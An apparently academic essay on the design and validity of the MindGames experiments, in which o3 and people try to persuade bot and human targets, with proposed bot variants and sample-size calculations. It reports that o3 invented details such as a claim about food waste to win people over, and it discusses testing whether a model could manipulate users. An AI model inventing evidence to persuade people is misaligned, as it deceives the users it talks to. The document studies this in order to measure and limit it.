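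They report many games in which a model described both players' knowledge correctly but the pair still failed to match. They see this as a weakness in acting on correct beliefs about others, which would be the gap between literal and functional theory of mind within a single answer. Some of these failures may have a simpler cause, since a match requires both players to choose well. A tailor who reasons perfectly and picks "scalpel" will still fail to match if the surgeon picks "stitches". Scoring each player's word separately, against the best choice given what that player knew, would show how often correct reasoning led to a bad choice.

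## What is traded away, and how to design around it

The three MindGames experiments mostly kept their internal validity in Campbell's sense, although Moore and colleagues describe each step towards real persuasion as giving some of it up. Campbell's sense concerns only whether the thing the researchers varied caused the result. In all three experiments, Moore and colleagues controlled which persuaders saw the target's knowledge and values. In the second and third, they also randomly assigned targets to face either o3 or a human persuader, so if o3's targets switched more often, the most likely reason is o3. The first experiment has a separate flaw, because the researchers had to rerun the human Revealed games later.

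Construct validity weakens from one experiment to the next because winning the game becomes weaker evidence that the persuader reasoned about the target's mind. A win against the bot is fair evidence that the persuader worked out the bot's information and preferences, but a win against a person may only mean that the person was being agreeable.

Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021), in *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, think researchers often overlook that readers with different background assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same result. People who talk only about internal and external validity tend to assume that each experiment supports one conclusion. For example, Moore and colleagues took o3's failure with the bot as a sign that o3 lacks planning theory of mind, but others could conclude that o3 is just bad at asking questions. More careful random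 assignment would not settle which conclusion is right.

Internal validity suffered in one respect, because many games were excluded. Moore and colleagues dropped a game if the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, was not the best one given what the target knew and valued. In the second experiment, this rule removed 182 of the 366 completed games. In the third, it removed 75% of the completed games with o3 and 49% of those with human persuaders. The persuaders can't have caused the difference between those two rates, since the targets hadn't heard from them yet. With only 79 participants, a few confused targets who each played several games could have produced much of it. Even so, the targets who remained in the two groups may have differed from each other.

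When Moore and colleagues put the dropped games back, o3's lead over people in the Hidden games of the third experiment went from undetectable (p = 0.58) to fairly clear (p = 0.007, or 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). That analysis also has a problem, because some targets in the restored games may have wanted the persuader's proposal from the start, which would count as a win without any persuasion.

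The comparison between experiments is weaker still. o3's rise from 6% to 51% compares two separate studies, and games were not randomly assigned to a bot or a human target. The rise is far too large to be explained by small changes, such as the slightly reworded scenarios. But a person differs from the bot in many ways at once, and these differences confound one another.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

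Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, doubt that internal and external validity conflict in general. They point out that methodologists often believe both that researchers have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and that external validity depends on internal validity, because there is no point in generalising a result that isn't real. If the second belief is true, it is hard to see how anyone could gain external validity by giving up internal validity.

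This argument works only if internal validity is all or nothing. A study needs some internal validity, but a researcher might still accept a little more doubt about the cause of a result in order to test it in many more settings.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also criticise the usual explanation of the trade-off, which is that control makes experiments artificial. They find "artificial" too vague to explain much, and they think field experiments can be artificial too. A field experiment that introduced money to a remote community that had never used it would surely feel stranger to the participants than doing simple sums for pay in a laboratory. They add that when an artificial task does cause a problem, the problem is often with construct validity. For example, putting tokens into a shared pot may be a poor measure of the trust or reciprocity that a theory is about.

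Jiménez-Buedo and Miller's main example is a field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a fine for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. More parents then came late, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini thought parents had begun to treat the fine as a price. Researchers could test that explanation by repeating the study in other settings with small variations, which is also how they would find out how widely the result holds. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller conclude that internal and external validity can't be at odds, because the same method improves both.

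Repeating Gneezy and Rustichini's study would help test the explanation about prices, but it would not fix an unfair comparison between the six centres and the other four. They report no important differences between the centres but don't explain how they chose the six. Drawing lots would help, but Shadish, Cook and Campbell noted in 2002 that organisations that let researchers assign treatments at random are probably less typical than those that only let researchers watch.

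Practical constraints largely determine what a study can show, although Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dismiss this one as purely practical. Unlike bots, human participants can drop out. Moore and colleagues planned 200 games per condition for their second experiment, but so many participants dropped out that they lowered the target to 100, and they ended up with between 35 and 62 usable games for each combination of persuader and condition. Researchers with limited budgets therefore face a trade-off, but it isn't logically necessary, and better designs can reduce it.

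*A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that the two kinds of validity increase or decrease together when researchers concentrate on the underlying theory. For example, if an experiment with MindGames showed that o3 wins because its targets volunteer information, researchers would have identified a cause and would also have a reason to expect o3 to do well with talkative people and badly with guarded ones.

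### The case for artificial tests

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments that don't resemble ordinary life. He argued that many of them are meant to test a theory's predictions about what happens in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen even if it rarely does, rather than to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, complained that both supporters and critics of experimental psychology still judged it by a behaviourist view of science that cognitive psychologists no longer held.

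Moore and colleagues defend their bot in much the same way. They compare it to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Hardly anyone needs to do this in daily life, but psychologists have learned a lot about attention from how hard people find it.

Mook's defence works better for successes than for failures. People's wins in the Hidden games, against a bot that broke the normal rules of conversation, are good evidence that people can plan in this way. o3's losses are much weaker evidence that o3 can't, because the bot's strangeness may have caused them.

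In the 1950s, Egon Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard. They sampled people carefully, because results from an unusual group may not hold for everyone else, but they used whatever situations were convenient and generalised from those without justifying it. Brunswik called for representative design, in which researchers also sample from the situations people actually encounter.

MindGames uses 100 games drawn at random from 10,000, but a program built all 10,000 so that a persuader who tells the target everything will lose. The 100 games therefore fairly represent what the program could produce, but they are a poor sample of the arguments people have with their relatives. They also use only five cover stories, so the results may not hold for other topics.

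Fully representative sampling can hide the ability that researchers want to study. People are usually right about where their things are. If 95 of every 100 everyday scenes involve true beliefs, a child who ignores beliefs and always gives an object's real location will be right 95% of the time. The false-belief task is informative because it uses the rare scenes in which belief and reality differ. Researchers therefore need contrived situations to find out whether someone has the ability, and a sample of ordinary ones to find out how often it matters.

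The evidence that laboratory results hold elsewhere is fairly encouraging. A comparison of 38 pairs of averaged results, each with one from the laboratory and one from the field, found a correlation of 0.73 between the effect sizes. All the topics had enough research for a meta-analysis, so they probably included an unusually large share of reliable findings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a larger comparison by Gregory Mitchell, in which 30 of 217 results, or 14%, went in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. Most of the reversals were in social psychology, which includes research on persuasion. Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge external validity separately for each finding and setting.

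### Matching the test to the claim

Some of the disagreement about artificial tests comes from using them to support different claims. Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model matches people's answers from the claim that it matches their computation. They also describe a stronger claim, that the shared computation works like a theory, inferring the beliefs and desires that would explain what someone does. They observe that most evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching answers, while most evidence against it concerns the computation, so both sides can be right.

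It is hard to test whether a model uses the same computation as people because psychologists disagree about which computation people use. Some think that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others think that people read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. It is easier to test whether the model's answers match people's, but that is often not what we want to know. Against the bot, o3's scores differed from people's in both conditions, but in the Revealed games o3 scored much higher, which is not a deficit.

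For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whether a system has an ability, whether it uses that ability, and whether it can persuade people.

| Claim | Suitable test | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| It has the ability | A controlled task with plenty of help, such as an example game or a menu of questions | Little, unless the help covered everything else the task requires |
| It uses the ability | The same task without help, in situations where the ability would be useful | It doesn't use the ability there, but might if prompted |
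| It can move people | Conversations with real listeners, compared with a control conversation | It didn't persuade these listeners under these instructions |

The Hidden condition of the bot experiment tests the second claim, though Moore and colleagues also used it to draw conclusions about the first. The menu version came closer to testing the first claim. The experiments with human targets address the third, but they had no control conversation, so we don't know how many targets would have switched after talking with someone who wasn't trying to persuade them.

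An AI company that wants to know whether its model could manipulate users needs evidence for the third claim. A low score against the bot should not reassure the company, since o3 scored low and still changed people's minds. But a large average change in attitudes would not show whether the model had found and exploited what a particular listener wanted or feared. To test for that, the company also has to vary what the model knows about each listener.

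### Changing one feature of the target at a time

Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with a person in a single step. A better study would add human features to the bot one at a time and keep the rest of the game the same.

The first change is to make the bot talkative, so that it opens the conversation by saying what it likes and dislikes and which five facts it knows. If o3 originally failed because it didn't find these things out, it should now win about 65% of its games, as it did when the information was on its screen. If its win rate stays near 6%, human cooperativeness probably explains little of its success with people. The bot needs to speak first because o3 tends to argue in its opening message and can't take back what it discloses. A second version, which volunteers the same information only after o3's opening message, would show how much arguing too early lowers o3's win rate.

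The next bot breaks ties in the persuader's favour. Before running new games, researchers could recalculate the outcomes of the published conversations under this rule, although o3 might have said different things to a bot that agreed sooner. A persuader would also win by chance far more often under this rule, as in the worked game about AI policy, so researchers would need to calculate a new chance rate for each bot.

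They could measure that rate directly with a scripted persuader that states a few of the nine facts at random, in plain sentences, and does nothing else. They should also test it on human targets. If it persuaded about a third of them, the 34% success rate of human persuaders in the second experiment would be no evidence of skill. If it persuaded only 10%, both o3 and people would have been doing something more effective than stating facts at random. This test would be easy to add, and it would probably clarify the existing results more than any other single change.

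A bot with changeable values is harder to build. One workable rule is that the bot starts to like an attribute when the persuader connects it to something the bot already likes. A bot that cares about public trust, for example, might come to value safety after hearing that safer models would earn more trust. The researchers would have to list the acceptable connections in advance, because otherwise the results would depend on whether GPT-4o judged an argument convincing. With this bot, a persuader would get some credit for the argument about regulation and trust that worked on a human target in the second experiment.

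These features may also interact. For example, knowing what the target cares about could matter more when one good fact is enough to win. Since bots cost little to run, the researchers could build all eight combinations of the three features and have o3 play 200 games against each. For each feature, they could then use all 1,600 games, comparing the 800 that have it with the 800 that don't. This is enough to estimate the feature's average effect to within about five percentage points.

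Human targets come last, first with assigned values and then with their own. If o3 did as well with people as with the friendliest bot, the three features would probably account for its success with people. If it did much better with people, we would have to look at things the bot can't respond to, such as warmth, an air of authority or made-up evidence.

### Checking what the persuader relies on

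The same study should vary the profile that persuaders see in the Revealed condition. Some would see the target's real knowledge and values, and others would see those of a different target, as in the wrong-profile experiments on political messages. If persuaders win equally often with either profile, they are not using it. The wrong profile also tests whether a persuader is keeping track of this particular target. If the target says something that contradicts the profile, a persuader who is keeping track should abandon it and start asking questions. This design would deceive the human persuaders, who would need an explanation afterwards.

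Each game should also have a matching version that uses the same numbers but doesn't involve a mind, like the one in which a scientist deals with an automated screening system. Slater and colleagues similarly matched each of their action tasks with questions about the same beliefs. People need to play the matching versions too, to show whether they draw on something specific to minds. If people do equally well on both versions, and o3 does too, the Hidden condition is mostly a test of gathering information.

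The researchers should also control message length. In the Hidden games of the second experiment, o3's messages averaged 254 characters and people's averaged 89. When Moore and colleagues tried to adjust for message length and the number of disclosures in their analysis, o3's advantage became larger and statistically significant (p = 0.007). But with averages so far apart, the adjustment depends on a guess about how people would have done if they had written nearly three times as much. It would be better to limit everyone to 100 characters, which leaves room for one fact and a short question. Since a tight limit may prevent a persuader from tailoring its arguments, half of the games should keep the original limit of 300.

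In the bot experiment, the software stopped persuaders from making false statements about the proposals. With human targets, it should also block details that aren't in the game, such as o3's claim about food waste. A comparison group without the block would show how much o3 gains from inventing details. If o3 succeeded much less often when limited to the nine facts, its reliance on invention would matter more to the people it talks to than whether it has theory of mind.

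Finally, the researchers should replay every conversation with a human target to all eight bots. Moore and colleagues' replay score covers only the original bot, which would almost never have switched. With all eight, the researchers could see which features are enough to produce a switch in each game, and could distinguish games in which the kind tie rule alone is enough from games in which no bot would have switched.

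### The same persuaders throughout

The existing experiments used different participants with the bot and with the human targets. Moore and colleagues suggest checking whether people who do well against the bot also do well at ordinary persuasion, as they should if planning theory of mind helps in real conversations.

The observed correlation would be smaller than the true one, because a handful of games is an unreliable measure of anyone's skill. If the true correlation were 0.5 and each measure had a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3. With a correlation of that size, the study would need about 85 persuaders for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Half of them should play the bot first and half should play people first, since practice at one may help with the other.

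Testing o3 alone can't show a correlation across models, because one model gives only one data point. The researchers would need dozens of models, and even then a correlation could simply reflect general improvement, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

### How many games it takes

In the second experiment, o3 won 51% of Hidden games and people won 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. For two groups of equal size and independent games, the number needed in each group is roughly

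n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. With 0.51 and 0.34, this gives 7.84 × 0.474 / 0.0289, or about 129 games per group. Moore and colleagues had 43 and 44. If the true difference was 17 points, a study of that size would have detected it only about 37% of the time, so the lack of significance is not much evidence that o3 and people were equally good.

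Even 129 is too few if the same people play several games, because a skilled persuader will tend to win all of them. The number must then be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per person and ρ is how similar one person's results are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Against the bot, some people never won and others won every time, so ρ may be high.

| Situation | Games needed per group |
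|---|---|
| Every game has a different persuader and target | 129 |
| Five games per person, ρ = 0.2 | 232 |
| Five games per person, ρ = 0.5 | 387 |
| Five games per person, ρ = 0.2, and only 45% of games usable | about 520 |

The last row uses the share of usable games in the second experiment, 184 of 413. The researchers could avoid much of that waste by having each target make a first choice before being randomly assigned to a persuader. Anyone who chose badly would get more practice or leave. Dropping a target would then waste a minute or two instead of a whole conversation, and could make the groups differ only by chance. Slater and colleagues similarly required people to pass two simple tasks before joining their study. Screening would make the targets less representative, however, because people outside experiments also misunderstand instructions.

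Having people play several games each is less of a problem when researchers compare each person's results across targets, because each persuader then serves as their own control. It would therefore make sense to run two separate groups. People in one group would play many games each, to show how success changes with the target, and people in the other would play one game each, for the comparison with o3.

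Testing whether a change in the target helps o3 more than it helps people requires the most games, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting an effect of a given size this way takes four groups instead of two, with about twice as many games in each. But between the first and second experiments, o3 gained 45 points and people gained 5, and about 40 independent games per group would be enough to detect a gap that large.

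### What would still be open

A persuader might succeed at every stage of this study without representing beliefs and desires as causes, if it had learned enough rules about asking, listening and choosing facts to cover all the games. The wrong profiles and the twins would make that less likely, but no behavioural test can rule it out, for people or models. With a model, researchers could at least run the missing experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, and alter the model's internal representation, during a game, of what the target values. If the next message changed to suit the new value, that would be much better evidence of planning with mental states than any success rate.

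The study would also leave Brunswik's complaint largely unanswered. It would show which features of a listener matter in a game about three proposals with nine facts, but researchers would have to sample conversations with doctors, salesmen and chatbots to find out how often those features matter there.

The results would also be specific to the models tested. The o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when Moore and colleagues published their results. The games with bots are cheap to repeat, but those with hundreds of human targets aren't. A sensible compromise is to run the bot games on every new model and pay for human targets only when a model's pattern of results changes, for example when one starts asking the original bot what it wants.
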